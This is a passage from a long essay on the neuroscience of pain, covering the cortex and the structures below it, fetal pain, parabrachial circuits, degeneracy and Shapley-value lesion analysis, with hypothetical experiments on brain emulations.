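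The silenced neurons included more than the 6% that responded only to pain, because the method labelled neurons that a pinprick or a touch had activated. Many of these probably respond to other unpleasant events. The tests for side effects covered only anxiety and reward, so the mice may also have become less bothered by loud noises or bitter tastes without the tests detecting it.

Later work found a similar target in the ACC. *Mimicking opioid analgesia in cortical pain circuits* (2024) describes neurons there that tracked the pain-related behaviour of mice and responded selectively to morphine. Nerve injury caused lasting changes in ACC activity, which morphine reversed. Morphine also reduced the mice's attempts to protect themselves or escape, but not their reflexes or their ability to detect a stimulus.

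The researchers then developed a gene therapy that lets a drug silence opioid-sensitive neurons in the ACC without affecting opioid receptors elsewhere in the body. In mice with nerve injuries, it relieved pain much as morphine did. If it worked in people, it might reduce how much pain bothers them without some of the dangers of opioids.

The two aspects of pain may separate before signals reach the cortex. Cen (2026), in *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions of trigeminal neuralgia*, reports that different groups of neurons in the parafascicular nucleus mediate the two aspects of a severe facial pain. This nucleus is part of the inner thalamus and sends signals to the ACC.

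### Why the choice of neurons matters

Neighbouring neurons can have opposite effects on pain. According to *Modulating Neural Circuits of Pain in Preclinical Models*, activating the fibres that run from the basolateral amygdala to the prefrontal cortex made animals more sensitive to pain. Activating the fibres from the basolateral amygdala to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) made pain less aversive, and inhibiting them made it more aversive. Removing the whole amygdala would remove both sets of neurons, and the effects of losing each might partly cancel out.

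Gu, Uhelski and colleagues (2015), in *Pain Inhibition by Optogenetic Activation of Specific Anterior Cingulate Cortical Neurons*, used light to activate only inhibitory neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) of mice, and the mice showed much less pain behaviour. Electrical stimulation of the ACC has been less effective, which Gu and colleagues attribute partly to the current activating both excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

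Inhibiting more of the ACC can relieve pain less effectively. In *GABAergic cell transplants in the anterior cingulate cortex reduce neuropathic pain aversiveness*, Juarez-Salinas, Braz and colleagues (2019) gave mice with nerve damage from chemotherapy transplants of cells that develop into inhibitory neurons. The transplants appeared to relieve ongoing pain when they filled only the front of the ACC, but the pain remained aversive when they also spread to the back.

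These results could explain why silencing some neurons in a mouse's amygdala reduces signs of unpleasantness, while Roger, who has no amygdala, finds ice water unbearable. The difference could also arise because Roger's brain had decades to adapt, while the silencing drug works only for a short time, or because a human amygdala contributes less to the unpleasantness of pain than a mouse's does. Silencing the same mouse neurons for months would help to show whether other neurons take over.

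Corder and colleagues cite evidence that damage to the human amygdala can remove the unpleasantness of pain. Part of it comes from H.M., an amnesic patient who felt much less pain from heat than other people. However, Feinstein and colleagues note that H.M. also had damaged peripheral nerves, which could have reduced his pain instead. Roger's case suggests that losing the amygdala isn't enough to remove pain's unpleasantness.

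### What a mouse can't report

Mice can't rate intensity and unpleasantness separately, so researchers infer them from behaviour. They usually treat reflexes as a sign of the sensory side of pain, and licking, escape and avoidance as signs of its unpleasantness. But a withdrawal reflex doesn't need the brain, so a mouse that pulls its paw away from a pin may feel the prick at full strength, faintly or not at all. Corder and colleagues may therefore have reduced the whole experience of pain, not only its unpleasantness.

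Silencing neurons in the ACC sometimes changes reflexes too. In *Electroacupuncture Relieves Neuropathic Pain by Suppressing ACC Pyramidal Activity via mGluR5 Inhibition*, silencing excitatory neurons there made mice with nerve injuries, but not uninjured mice, slower to withdraw from pressure and heat. A drug that silences the wrong set of neurons in the ACC could therefore weaken protective reactions as well as reduce distress.

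Avoidance is also ambiguous, because a mouse that lingers on a painfully hot floor may not mind the heat, or it may be bad at learning which places to avoid. The second explanation is plausible because the amygdala is important for learning about danger. But poor learning doesn't explain why the mice paid less attention to a paw that had just been pricked, since attending to the paw requires no memory of earlier pain.

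In another common test, researchers give an animal a painkiller in one chamber but not in another, and later let it choose between them. An animal in constant pain usually prefers the chamber where it got relief, while an animal without pain has no relief to gain. The mice with transplants in the front of the ACC showed no preference for the chamber where they had received the painkiller gabapentin, so Juarez-Salinas and colleagues concluded that the transplants had already relieved their pain.

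*Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions in the mesocorticolimbic reward system in opioid use disorder* describes a similar result with a different interpretation. After researchers destroyed neurons with opioid receptors in the front of the ACC, animals no longer preferred a place where they had received pain relief. The review attributes this to the loss of the reward that relief normally brings. If so, the animals could have been in as much pain as before but unable to enjoy its relief.

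The animals still learned to prefer a place where they had received cocaine, so they hadn't lost the capacity for reward in general. But this doesn't show whether they were still in pain. The same review describes another experiment, in which activating opioid receptors in the ACC, which generally makes neurons less active, led injured rats to prefer the place where this was done. That preference is better evidence of relief than the absence of a preference.

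An emulation of a person could rate both the intensity and the unpleasantness of a pain. Researchers could label the neurons that were active during a painful stimulus, silence different groups of them, and ask for both ratings each time they repeated the stimulus. If only the unpleasantness rating fell, this would be stronger evidence than experiments on mice can provide that the silenced neurons were needed for unpleasantness. Researchers would also need to ask about loud noises, bitter tastes and bad news, to check whether the emulation minded those less too.

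## Whether structures below the cortex are enough for pain

Roger lost his insula, ACC and amygdala but kept most of his thalamus and brainstem, and he still found ice water unbearable. If the thalamus and brainstem can produce pain by themselves, silencing an emulation's cortex would leave the pain and probably remove the emulation's ability to report it. A cruder model, with a brainstem and almost no cortex, might also be able to suffer.

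Few researchers doubt that the cortex shapes pain in a healthy adult, but there is disagreement about whether any pain is possible without it. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, a minority of researchers think the upper brainstem produces conscious experience, while most think brainstem activity only keeps the rest of the brain in a state where experience is possible. The article concludes that the evidence doesn't definitively rule out the minority view.

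### Damaged parietal lobes and animals without a cortex

In 1911 the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed that pain becomes conscious in the thalamus and that the cortex plays no essential part in it. They had examined patients with damage to the parietal lobe, which contains S1, and found no permanent effect on pain. However, Head later noted that patients could lose the feeling of pain if the damage was recent, was still spreading or caused seizures.

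These exceptions are hard for the theory to explain, because fresh damage to the cortex shouldn't affect pain if the cortex has no part in it. Perhaps a new injury also disturbs the thalamus for a while, or perhaps other cortical areas gradually take over. We can't tell which from these patients, because damage to a parietal lobe leaves most of the cortex intact.

In animals, researchers have removed the whole neocortex, the layered tissue that makes up most of the human cortex. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* reports that the animals keep their emotional responses, and treats this as evidence of consciousness without a cortex. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* disputes that reading. It also notes some confusion about one much-cited group of rats. They were supposed to lack only the cortex, but a later account described them as mesencephalic, meaning the midbrain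 was the highest part of the brain still working.

If the later account is right, the rats' behaviour is even more remarkable, but it supports a role for the midbrain in feeling pain, not Head and Holmes's claim about the thalamus. Either a midbrain is enough for feeling, or an animal can do everything the rats did without feeling anything.

### Children born with almost no cortex

Hydranencephaly is a rare condition in which a child is born with fluid in place of most of the cerebral hemispheres. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, cited these children as evidence that the brainstem can support consciousness in humans.

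Merker joined an internet group for parents and carers and read more than 26,000 of their messages, saving about 1,200 that seemed informative. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes at length Merker's description of them as awake and responsive in ways that a neurologist would ordinarily count as conscious. Shewmon and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion about four other children. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reports that some of the children Merker described took the initiative despite their limited movement, for example by learning to throw a switch that activated a toy.

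Merker also offered a reason why consciousness might depend on the brainstem. To choose its next action, an animal has to combine information about its surroundings, its needs and its possible actions. Merker argues that this happens in a region running from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head towards things, to the hypothalamus. As *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing* summarises the argument, feelings and moods influence the decision. On this theory, a burn feels bad because the bad feeling helps determine what the animal does next, and the cortex adds detail to an experience that is already there.

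The observations are hard to explain as reflexes, because they include children learning to operate a toy with a switch. But they come mostly from parents, who know their children well and have strong reasons to see signs of awareness, and from one scientist who selected the most informative messages. The children lack most of the cortex but may still have some of it. Learning to use a switch also isn't evidence of pain in particular.

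Coenen (2007), in *Consciousness without a cortex, but what kind of consciousness is this?*, objects that Merker doesn't separate two meanings of "conscious": being awake and having experiences. Coenen agrees that the midbrain is crucial for being awake. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't tell us whether these children have experiences, as Merker thinks, or are only awake, as someone who already believes that experience needs a cortex would conclude.

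Even if the children can feel pain, an adult who suddenly lost the cortex might not, because a brainstem that develops without a cortex may do things that an ordinary brainstem doesn't. An emulation of an adult with its cortex silenced would be more like that adult than like the children.

### The dispute over fetal pain

A fetus has a brainstem and a thalamus well before it has a working cortex, so the same disagreement arises about when it could first feel pain. *The fetal pain paradox* describes two hypotheses. One is that pain requires working connections from the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex, which develop after 24 to 28 weeks of pregnancy. The other is that deeper structures or the subplate, a temporary layer of neurons beneath the developing cortex, could support pain before 24 weeks, and possibly as early as 12.

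According to *Fetal Pain*, a 2026 review, Stuart Derbyshire once suggested that a response worth calling pain needs about 12 months of brain development after birth. But in 2020, he and John Bockmann, who disagree about the morality of abortion, argued together that neuroscience can't rule out fetal pain between 12 and 24 weeks of gestation.

"Reconsidering fetal pain" relies partly on Roger, a patient who still felt pain after extensive damage to his insula and anterior cingulate cortex, and partly on people born unable to feel pain whose pain matrix responded normally to a pinprick. The paper takes these cases as evidence that pain can be separated from activity in the cortex. It adds that fibres from the thalamus reach the subplate, a temporary layer beneath the developing cortex, at about 12 weeks, and that in ferrets the subplate responds to sounds in an orderly map much like the one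 in the mature auditory cortex. The paper proposes a simple kind of pain, which a fetus might feel without knowing that it was hurting or connecting the pain with anything else.

Mississippi drew on their article when it defended its ban on most abortions after 15 weeks before the US Supreme Court. In response, Salomons and Iannetti (2022), two scientists whose own experiments the article had cited, wrote *Fetal pain and its relevance to abortion policy*. They explain that their study of people who can't feel pain found a cortical response without pain. Showing that the cortex is unnecessary for pain would require the reverse, pain without a cortex. Roger's case doesn't show this either, because much of his cortex survived.

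This part of the reply seems clearly right. But Salomons and Iannetti also conclude that a fetus can't feel pain before its cortex develops, and that doesn't follow from the failure of their opponents' evidence. Their conclusion rests on what they call a long-standing consensus that pain needs a cortex, which is the point Merker disputes.

The behaviour of fetuses doesn't settle whether structures below the cortex are enough for pain. During surgery, fetuses pull away from instruments and make faces that resemble an adult's expression of pain. Salomons and Iannetti argue that even fruit flies react to injury, and that nociception can produce such reactions without pain. *Fetal Pain* reports that hormonal responses to painful procedures appear from the middle of the second trimester and that opioids reduce them, but finds no proof that the early circuits are enough for conscious pain.

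Doctors have to act before anyone resolves whether structures below the cortex are enough for pain. They assess and treat pain in infants born before 24 weeks, and for decades they have used behaviour, hormones and other bodily signs to guide pain relief in fetal surgery.

### How a laser pulse reaches awareness

The best human evidence that the cortex plays a role in becoming aware of pain comes from electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that the first cortical response to a painful laser pulse on the skin appears in the posterior insula and S2 after about 180 to 230 milliseconds.

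In *Pain networks from the inside* (2016), Bastuji, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues tracked brain activity over the rest of the first second. They recorded from 16 regions and used patients' deliberate movements in response to the pulse to estimate when the patients became aware of it. The posterior insula, operculum, mid-cingulate cortex and amygdala all became active before that point. Activity in the anterior insula, prefrontal cortex and rear parietal cortex started later and developed at about the time of awareness. The hippocampus, which is important for memory, and the front and rear parts of the cingulate cortex responded last and stayed active well after the patients felt the pulse.

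In *Convergence of sensory and limbic noxious input into the anterior insula*, the same group looked more closely at ten patients with electrodes in the amygdala, the posterior insula and the anterior insula. The anterior insula responded about 30 milliseconds after the other two areas. Activity in the posterior insula and the amygdala showed no measurable coordination, but after about 700 milliseconds, activity in the amygdala and the anterior insula began to fluctuate together at around eight cycles a second.

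The researchers wanted to know whether the amygdala or the insula was leading. One cycle lasted about 126 milliseconds, and the amygdala seemed to be 8 milliseconds ahead. In a repeating rhythm, though, being 8 milliseconds ahead looks the same as being 118 milliseconds behind. Signals between nearby cortical areas usually take less than 20 milliseconds, so the amygdala was probably leading. The researchers suggest that the anterior insula combines emotional signals from the amygdala with sensory signals from the posterior insula, and so helps turn nociception into pain. They add that this kind of coordination doesn't prove that one area influences the other.

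These recordings fit the idea that pain becomes conscious only when activity has spread widely through the cortex. But planning a deliberate movement also takes frontal and parietal activity, so some of the recorded activity may reflect preparation to respond rather than awareness. The 16 regions didn't include the brainstem or the thalamus. If a feeling of pain began there and the cortex then identified and reported it, the recordings could look the same.

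### What would change anyone's mind

People who think the cortex is necessary for pain, including Salomons and Iannetti, usually treat a person's own report as the best evidence of pain. *Pain Perception in Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome* quotes a well-known clinical definition on which pain is "whatever the experiencing person says it is". But speaking depends on the cortex, and any deliberate signal probably does too. A person without a cortex could therefore never report pain, even if they felt it, so we can infer almost nothing from the lack of a report.

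People who think the brainstem is enough for pain count flexible behaviour as evidence. If an animal without a cortex learned to seek out a painkiller only when injured, they would find that much more convincing than if it pulled back its paw. It should also trouble people who think pain requires a cortex, since a withdrawal reflex can't explain it. They could still reply that an animal can learn to reduce a harmful signal without feeling it, as a thermostat corrects the temperature without feeling cold, but this reply gets less convincing as the behaviour becomes more varied.

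An emulation would allow a cleaner experiment, but the result might not resolve the dispute. Researchers could let the signal from a burned hand reach the brainstem and block every path by which the signal or its effects might reach the cortex, while leaving the cortex able to produce speech. If the emulation then said that its hand felt fine, Salomons and Iannetti could take this as support for their view. Merker could answer that the brainstem was in pain but the cortex, which produced the report, had no access to that pain.

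Some of the disagreement is about what to call pain. Salomons and Iannetti emphasise that adult pain includes worries about what it means, and that a fetus can't have learned such associations. Derbyshire and Bockmann would agree, but they think a simpler pain could still matter morally. Salomons and Iannetti also accept that a fetus unable to feel what adults feel might still feel something. Anyone hoping to remove suffering from an emulation should care about the simpler pain as well, because it might remain even if silencing the cortex removed the worries.

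### The parabrachial nucleus

The structures below the cortex may be good places to block pain, whether or not they can produce it alone. The parabrachial nucleus is an obvious candidate. In cats, about 6,000 spinal neurons send fibres to it, while about 1,500 contribute to the spinothalamic tract, according to *Separation of Channels Subserving Approach and Avoidance/Escape*. *Pain Perception and Modulation* describes the nucleus as a primary gateway through which danger signals reach higher brain areas. The nucleus can also trigger escape through other brainstem cells without those higher areas, which is another reason not to treat escape as proof of felt pain.

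The nucleus contains dozens of kinds of neuron, and researchers can now switch some of them on or off separately in mice. In *A spinoparabrachial circuit defined by Tacr1 expression drives pain*, activating one small group didn't cause pain behaviour by itself but made mice react much more strongly to painful stimuli. When the researchers silenced it, the mice ignored long-lasting painful stimuli.

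Allen, Rodríguez-Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Parabrachial bombesin receptor subtype 3 neurons facilitate heat hypersensitivity in persistent pain*, studied an overlapping group of neurons that carry a receptor called Brs3. In healthy mice, these neurons barely responded even to painful heat. Three days after an injection that inflamed a paw, they responded strongly. Silencing them made the mice slower to pull the inflamed paw away from heat but had no effect on their oversensitivity to pressure. Mice that had lost the neurons before the injection became oversensitive to pressure but not to heat.

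After nerve damage, too, silencing the Brs3 neurons reduced oversensitivity to heat, but the mice remained oversensitive to pressure, brushing and cold. Allen and colleagues conclude that different parabrachial neurons process heat and pressure separately during persistent pain. But they acknowledge that they measured reflex-like reactions and didn't test whether the mice minded the heat less.

Some parabrachial neurons make CGRP, a signalling molecule, and act as an alarm for many kinds of threat. *Calcitonin Gene‐Related Peptide (CGRP)‐Expressing Neurons in the External Lateral Parabrachial Area* (2025) reports that silencing or deleting them almost stopped pain from disturbing the sleep of mice. The mice may have been in less pain, or the same pain may have stopped waking them.

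Even one group of neurons can affect pain in more than one way. Singh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Differential utilization of PACAP and glutamate in parabrachial neurons*, disrupted two of the chemicals that neurons in part of the parabrachial nucleus use to send signals. The effects on sensitivity after nerve injury, behaviour during inflammation and loss of appetite after stress differed depending on which chemical they disrupted. A map of the connections in an emulation might therefore not be enough to find the right target.

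### A loop through the medial thalamus

The parabrachial nucleus also sends signals to the parafascicular nucleus in the inner thalamus. Cen studied this connection in mice with an injured facial nerve. Silencing the parabrachial neurons that pass signals from the face to the parafascicular nucleus made the mice less anxious, and they came to prefer the chamber where these neurons were silenced. Their faces remained just as sensitive to touch.

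Some neurons in the inner part of the parafascicular nucleus send signals back to the parabrachial nucleus, completing a loop. Silencing these return connections relieved both the anxiety and the facial sensitivity. Activating the loop every day for a week made uninjured mice anxious and their faces oversensitive, and both effects lasted more than two weeks after the activation stopped. Activating the outer part of the parafascicular nucleus for a week also made the face more sensitive, but only until the activation ended.

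This is good evidence that a loop below the cortex can help keep pain going. It doesn't show that the loop can produce pain by itself, because these mice had a working cortex and the parafascicular nucleus sends signals widely. It does suggest that a brief intervention in the loop could have lasting effects, so an emulation could remain in pain after researchers had restored every connection they had changed.

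### Several routes with some narrow places

If nearly all pain signals had to pass through one of these structures, blocking it might stop pain whatever the cortex did. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstruction of a spino-brain-spinal cord circuit drives chronic mechanical pain*, tested this for one kind of pain. In mice, they traced two parallel routes from the spinal cord through the thalamus to the somatosensory cortex. After nerve damage, silencing either route alone made no difference to the animals' oversensitivity to pressure, but silencing both at once abolished it. The mice also stopped avoiding a place where the researchers had touched the injured paw, so the effect went beyond reflexes.

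From the somatosensory cortex, the signals travel to the superior colliculus and then to neurons in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, which send fibres back down to the spinal cord. These neurons in the medulla come closer to being a bottleneck. Destroying them before an injury prevented oversensitivity to pressure, and once they were destroyed, repeatedly activating the earlier stages of the circuit no longer caused it. But their loss only partly prevented oversensitivity to heat after inflammation, and silencing them in mice with long-standing nerve damage did not relieve signs of anxiety or depression.

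Silencing the periaqueductal grey's excitatory connections to the medulla changed neither normal sensitivity nor the oversensitivity after injury. Textbook accounts would suggest that it drives these neurons, since it controls pain signals through the medulla. But the result fits its better-known role in reducing pain. Removing the periaqueductal grey from an emulation would therefore make little sense as a way to relieve pain, and could remove one of the brain's own ways of relieving it.

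Wang and colleagues' circuit also makes it harder to separate the cortex's role in pain from the role of the structures below it. The superior colliculus, which is central to Merker's theory, helped to sustain pain in this circuit only while it received signals from the somatosensory cortex. Silencing that connection restored normal sensitivity to pressure. So at least one form of lasting pain in mice seems to depend on the cortex, although this doesn't show that all pain does.

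Silencing any stage of the circuit had little effect on how uninjured mice reacted to painful stimuli. Wang and colleagues suggest that the route through the parabrachial nucleus may carry ordinary, short-lived pain. But Allen and colleagues also removed the Brs3 neurons they studied without changing normal reactions to heat. Some of these reactions need only the spinal cord, so the mice might have felt less pain than their behaviour suggested. Still, the researchers did not find a group of neurons whose loss removed every sign of pain.

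The structures below the cortex therefore seem to carry pain along several routes, some of which depend on small groups of neurons that are each important for a particular kind of lasting pain. The neurons in the medulla matter most for pressure, and the Brs3 neurons for heat. Shutting down the whole parabrachial nucleus would block more kinds of pain, but the nucleus also helps control breathing, hunger, body temperature and wakefulness. If Merker is right, researchers who had silenced the entire cortex of an emulation would still have to find and block the routes beneath it.

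## Why removing one region may not remove a function

Researchers who silenced the two parallel routes only one at a time in the mice with nerve damage would have concluded that neither route mattered. If other kinds of pain work this way, researchers could test every region of the brain by removing one at a time and find none that seemed to matter.

### Spare parts and substitutes

Redundancy means that several identical parts do the same job. The review *Degeneracy* gives the example of the heart's pacemaker cells, many of which generate the same rhythm, so the heart doesn't depend on any one of them. Degeneracy means that structurally different parts can produce the same result. Goaillard and Dufour (2014), in *The pros and cons of degeneracy*, illustrate it with the genetic code, in which several three-letter sequences specify the amino acid serine, so some mutations leave the protein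 unchanged. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally collected many such examples in 2001 and argued that degeneracy occurs throughout biology.

Someone who has found one redundant part can look for others like it, but degenerate parts may share only one result, and each may also do things the other can't. A reader can pronounce most words either by recognising them whole or by sounding out the letters. Someone who can no longer recognise whole words can still read "market" aloud, but will probably stumble over "yacht".

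Degeneracy is hard to detect with brain scans or lesion studies alone. Price and Friston (2002), in *Degeneracy and cognitive anatomy*, point out that if two systems are active during a task, a scan of a healthy person doesn't show that either would be enough on its own. A patient who has lost one of them may perform normally, so the lesion doesn't show this either. Price and Friston recommend combining lesion studies with scans of both healthy people and patients. Researchers once hoped that lesions would identify the region necessary for each function and that scans would identify the sufficient one. According to *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, degeneracy forced them to consider that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area" for any behaviour.

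### A brain with two routes to pain

Suppose a brain has two routes that can each sustain pain alone. Removing either one changes nothing because the other still works, but removing both abolishes pain. Tests that lesion only one route at a time would therefore measure no contribution from either, although together they account for all the pain.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort fairly, gives a better answer. It is the average difference a part makes over every order in which the parts could be removed. If pain counts as 1 and no pain as 0, the calculation is short:

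| Order of removal | Fall in pain when A is removed | Fall in pain when B is removed |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 1 |
| B, then A | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two values add up to 1, which represents all of the pain. But a surgeon couldn't tell from a value of 1/2 what to cut. If A and B were successive stages of a single route, removing either one would stop the pain. The region removed first would get full credit, so each would again average 1/2.

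To tell two alternative routes from two stages of one route, researchers can take what the pair contributes and subtract what each part contributes when the other is missing. If the whole function counts as 1, two alternative routes give 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and a negative number means that their functions overlap. Two stages of one route give 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, because neither stage contributes anything without the other.

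Large groups of substitutes can also be easy to overlook. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* compares the brain to an orchestra, in which the other string players can usually cover for one who leaves, but losing the whole section would greatly harm the performance. If ten routes could each sustain pain, each would have a Shapley value of only 1/10, and a researcher looking for the most important regions might ignore all ten.

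### Too many combinations to test

Nobody would know in advance which two regions to remove. Suppose researchers divided an emulation's brain into 486 regions, as one scanning study of pain did with real brains. Those regions would form 117,855 pairs (486 × 485 ÷ 2) and about 19 million triples. At one minute per test, removing each region alone would take about eight hours, testing the pairs would take 82 days, and testing the triples would take 36 years. Running many copies of the emulation at once would shorten this, but testing every possible combination would still be infeasible because the number of combinations has 147 digits.

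Researchers can instead sample the combinations. They put the regions in a random order, remove them one by one, and record how much each removal changes the result. Then they repeat this with other orders and average the changes for each region. A thousand random orders of 486 regions would take at most 486,000 tests. If pain depended only on routes A and B, and either was enough to produce it, pain would stop in every order when researchers removed the second of the two. Each route would be second in about 500 orders, so this method would find both even though no single lesion had any effect.

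The results would be much harder to interpret in a brain. Once half the regions had been removed in a random order, the emulation would probably have stopped working altogether. The regions with the highest Shapley values might be the ones that keep it awake or allow it to report pain. Researchers could limit each lesion to a few regions and also measure other abilities. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends the Shapley method to calculate what each unit in an artificial neural network contributes to each of the network's outputs. A similar analysis of an emulation could compare a region's contribution to pain reports with its contribution to speech and alertness.

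### Lesions in a network that plays a computer game

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) tested how far single lesions can mislead by damaging a small network that played the arcade game Space Invaders, averaging 337 points compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They removed its neurons and connections one at a time, then in combinations drawn from 1,000 random orders.

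Removing one particular neuron made almost no difference to the network's play. But removing only that neuron's inhibitory connection to itself harmed play more than removing any other connection. This seems paradoxical, since removing the neuron also removes that connection.

The neuron's output meant "do nothing". When the neuron lost its self-inhibition, a signal from another neuron drove it so strongly that the player froze. With the whole neuron removed, the player could no longer freeze. The network also played normally again when the researchers removed both the self-inhibition and the incoming signal. The analysis of combined lesions ranked this neuron as the most important in the network.

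In the Sprague effect, a second lesion reverses the harm done by a first. Neuroscientists described it first in cats and later in humans, and Brown-Séquard's second cut, which restored sensitivity in animals, looks similar. A lesion that worsens an emulation's pain might therefore have removed an inhibition, and a second lesion elsewhere might relieve the pain. Researchers would miss this if they only tested each lesion separately.

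Single lesions can also make a part look more specialised than it is. Jonas and Kording simulated a microprocessor and disabled its transistors one at a time to see which games it could still start. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game, but those transistors performed simple operations and weren't dedicated to any game. Similarly, a lesion that abolished pain but didn't affect the results of a few other tests might have removed a much more general function.

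The game-playing network shows that single lesions can mislead in a very simple system. It had only 19 neurons and played badly, so it can't show how often they mislead in brains. Its connections were fixed, so the paradoxical results didn't depend on learning or healing.

### How pain could survive a lesion

If an emulation still feels pain after a lesion, and the lesion removed something that normally contributes to pain, there are three likely explanations. A second route may already have been active, a silent route may have taken over, or the network may have reorganised over weeks. *Degenerate neuronal systems sustaining cognitive functions* (2004) describes all three possibilities for mental functions in general. In their simplest forms, they predict different results:

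| Explanation | Second route before the lesion | Pain just after the lesion | Pain later if connections can't change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second route was already active | Active during pain | Continues | Continues |
| A silent route took over | Inactive during pain | Continues, perhaps after a short gap | Continues |
| The network reorganised | Unable to sustain pain | Stops, then returns | Stays away |

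Timing can therefore separate reorganisation from the other two explanations, but only if someone tests for pain soon after the lesion. Nobody tested Roger until 27 years after his illness, so any of the three could explain his pain in ice water. The return of pain months after a cordotomy looks more like reorganisation.

However, the slow return of a function doesn't prove that the brain has reorganised, because an existing but silent route may need practice. In *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) built a model that simulated hearing a word and repeating it, using either a preferred system or a less practised alternative. When they disconnected the preferred system completely, the model switched to the alternative, which could improve with experience. Partial damage to both systems did much more long-term harm, partly because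 the model could not easily identify which system would work better.

Sajid and colleagues designed the model with two systems, so it isn't evidence of whether pain has two. It does suggest that weakening two routes could sometimes reduce a function more than destroying one.

Reversible silencing helps because it can be brief enough to give the brain little time to reorganise. If silencing a region for a minute stops pain but silencing it for a month doesn't, the brain has probably adapted. If silencing it for a minute has no effect, either another route was available at once or the region never contributed to pain. Researchers would have to silence it together with other regions to find out which. Recording from the other route beforehand could show whether it was already active, but not whether that activity was enough to cause pain.

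An emulation would allow a more direct test of reorganisation. Researchers could make the same lesion in two copies and prevent the connections from changing in one. If pain returned only in the copy that could still change, reorganisation or practice must have been necessary. But freezing the connections could disrupt ordinary thought and memory, so researchers would need to check that an undamaged frozen copy still felt pain normally.

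A function may also depend on a single system in each person, but on different systems in different people. Averaging results across many patients could then wrongly suggest that no region is necessary for anyone. A lesion that worked in one person's emulation might also fail in another's.

### Different faults in the same painful nerve

The most detailed evidence of degeneracy in pain comes from sensory neurons outside the brain. Ratté, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Criticality and degeneracy in injury-induced changes in primary afferent excitability*, studied myelinated neurons in rats. Many such neurons normally signal harmless touch, but after a nerve injury they can help make touch painful. A healthy one fires only once, when a steady current begins, while an injured one may keep firing.

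Steven Prescott's team used a computer model to work out why. Sodium flowing into a neuron pushes it towards firing, and potassium flowing out holds it back. The model predicted that repeated firing would begin abruptly once the sodium flow exceeded the potassium flow by enough, whichever of the two had changed.

The researchers tested this prediction in neurons from the skin of uninjured rats. Blocking potassium channels (pores that let potassium through) caused repeated firing in 8 of 15 neurons. They also added sodium current with a dynamic clamp, a computer-controlled electrode that injects the current that extra channels would carry, and 9 of 19 neurons fired repeatedly. Making both changes together caused repeated firing in 7 of 8 neurons in which neither change alone had been enough.

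They could also reverse the effects of real nerve injuries. Adding potassium current stopped the repeated firing in all 10 neurons they tested, and reducing sodium current stopped it in all four. So several different molecular changes are each enough to make these neurons overexcitable. A tipping point could also help explain why pain sometimes starts long after an injury, since molecular changes could build up unnoticed until the neuron crosses it.

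Overexcitability is easy to reverse in the laboratory, yet nerve pain is hard to treat. Ratté and colleagues suggest that injured neurons may regulate themselves towards the wrong level of excitability. When a drug blocks one channel, the neuron could gradually compensate by adjusting others. Their experiments were too short for this to happen, so they show that the idea is possible but not that it explains why treatments fail.

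In a later study from Prescott's group, *Similar excitability through different sodium channels and implications for the analgesic efficacy*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that mouse nociceptors relied on the sodium channel Nav1.8 a few hours after removal from the body. After four to seven days in a dish, they were about as excitable but relied on Nav1.7 and Nav1.3 instead. The researchers then blocked whichever of Nav1.8 and Nav1.7 a neuron relied on and used a dynamic clamp to imitate the other. Repeated firing returned in all seven neurons they tested.

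Inflammation caused a similar shift in living mice. A drug that blocks Nav1.7 made mice with an inflamed paw less sensitive to heat and touch, but had no effect on healthy mice. The drug's effect therefore depended on which channel the neurons were using at the time. This may be one reason Nav1.7 blockers have repeatedly failed in clinical trials, although other researchers have argued that the drugs didn't block enough of the channels.

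Goaillard and Dufour suggest that drugs for nerve pain might work better if they acted on two or more kinds of channel. But a single target is sometimes enough. *Chasing the Wrong Door for 30 Years* (Ancuceanu, Ribigan and colleagues, 2026) reports that suzetrigine, which selectively blocks Nav1.8, was approved for acute pain after performing about as well as an opioid combined with paracetamol in large trials. *Pharmacological inhibition of NaV1.8 by suzetrigine reveals potent analgesic potential* reports that its benefit in nerve pain is limited. This could be because injured neurons now rely on other channels, or because some nerve pain begins in neurons that don't use Nav1.8.

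These results concern channels within a neuron and don't show that whole brain regions can replace one another. In an emulation, researchers could overcome this kind of degeneracy by silencing the neuron, since it then couldn't fire whichever channels it had. They would still have to silence any other neurons that could produce the same pain.

### Narrow places and misplaced cuts

Degeneracy has limits, and some functions depend on a single part. People born without working Nav1.7 channels don't feel pain from ordinary injuries, even though their nervous systems have had a lifetime to compensate. This may not be only because pain signals are blocked. Xie and colleagues note that losing the channel also increases the activity of the body's own opioids, and that naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, can restore some sensitivity to pain. Ancuceanu and colleagues add that people without the channel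 can still have nerve pain.

A bottleneck can also exist alongside alternative routes. Suppose that routes A and B both lead to region C, and that pain can't occur without C. Of the six orders in which the three can be removed, the pain stops when C is removed in four, when A is removed in one, and when B is removed in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for C and 1/6 each for A and B. A search using single lesions would find C, because removing it alone stops the pain. The mouse neurons in the medulla that sustain oversensitivity to pressure may be a partial example, since the two parallel routes both feed into the circuit that reaches them.

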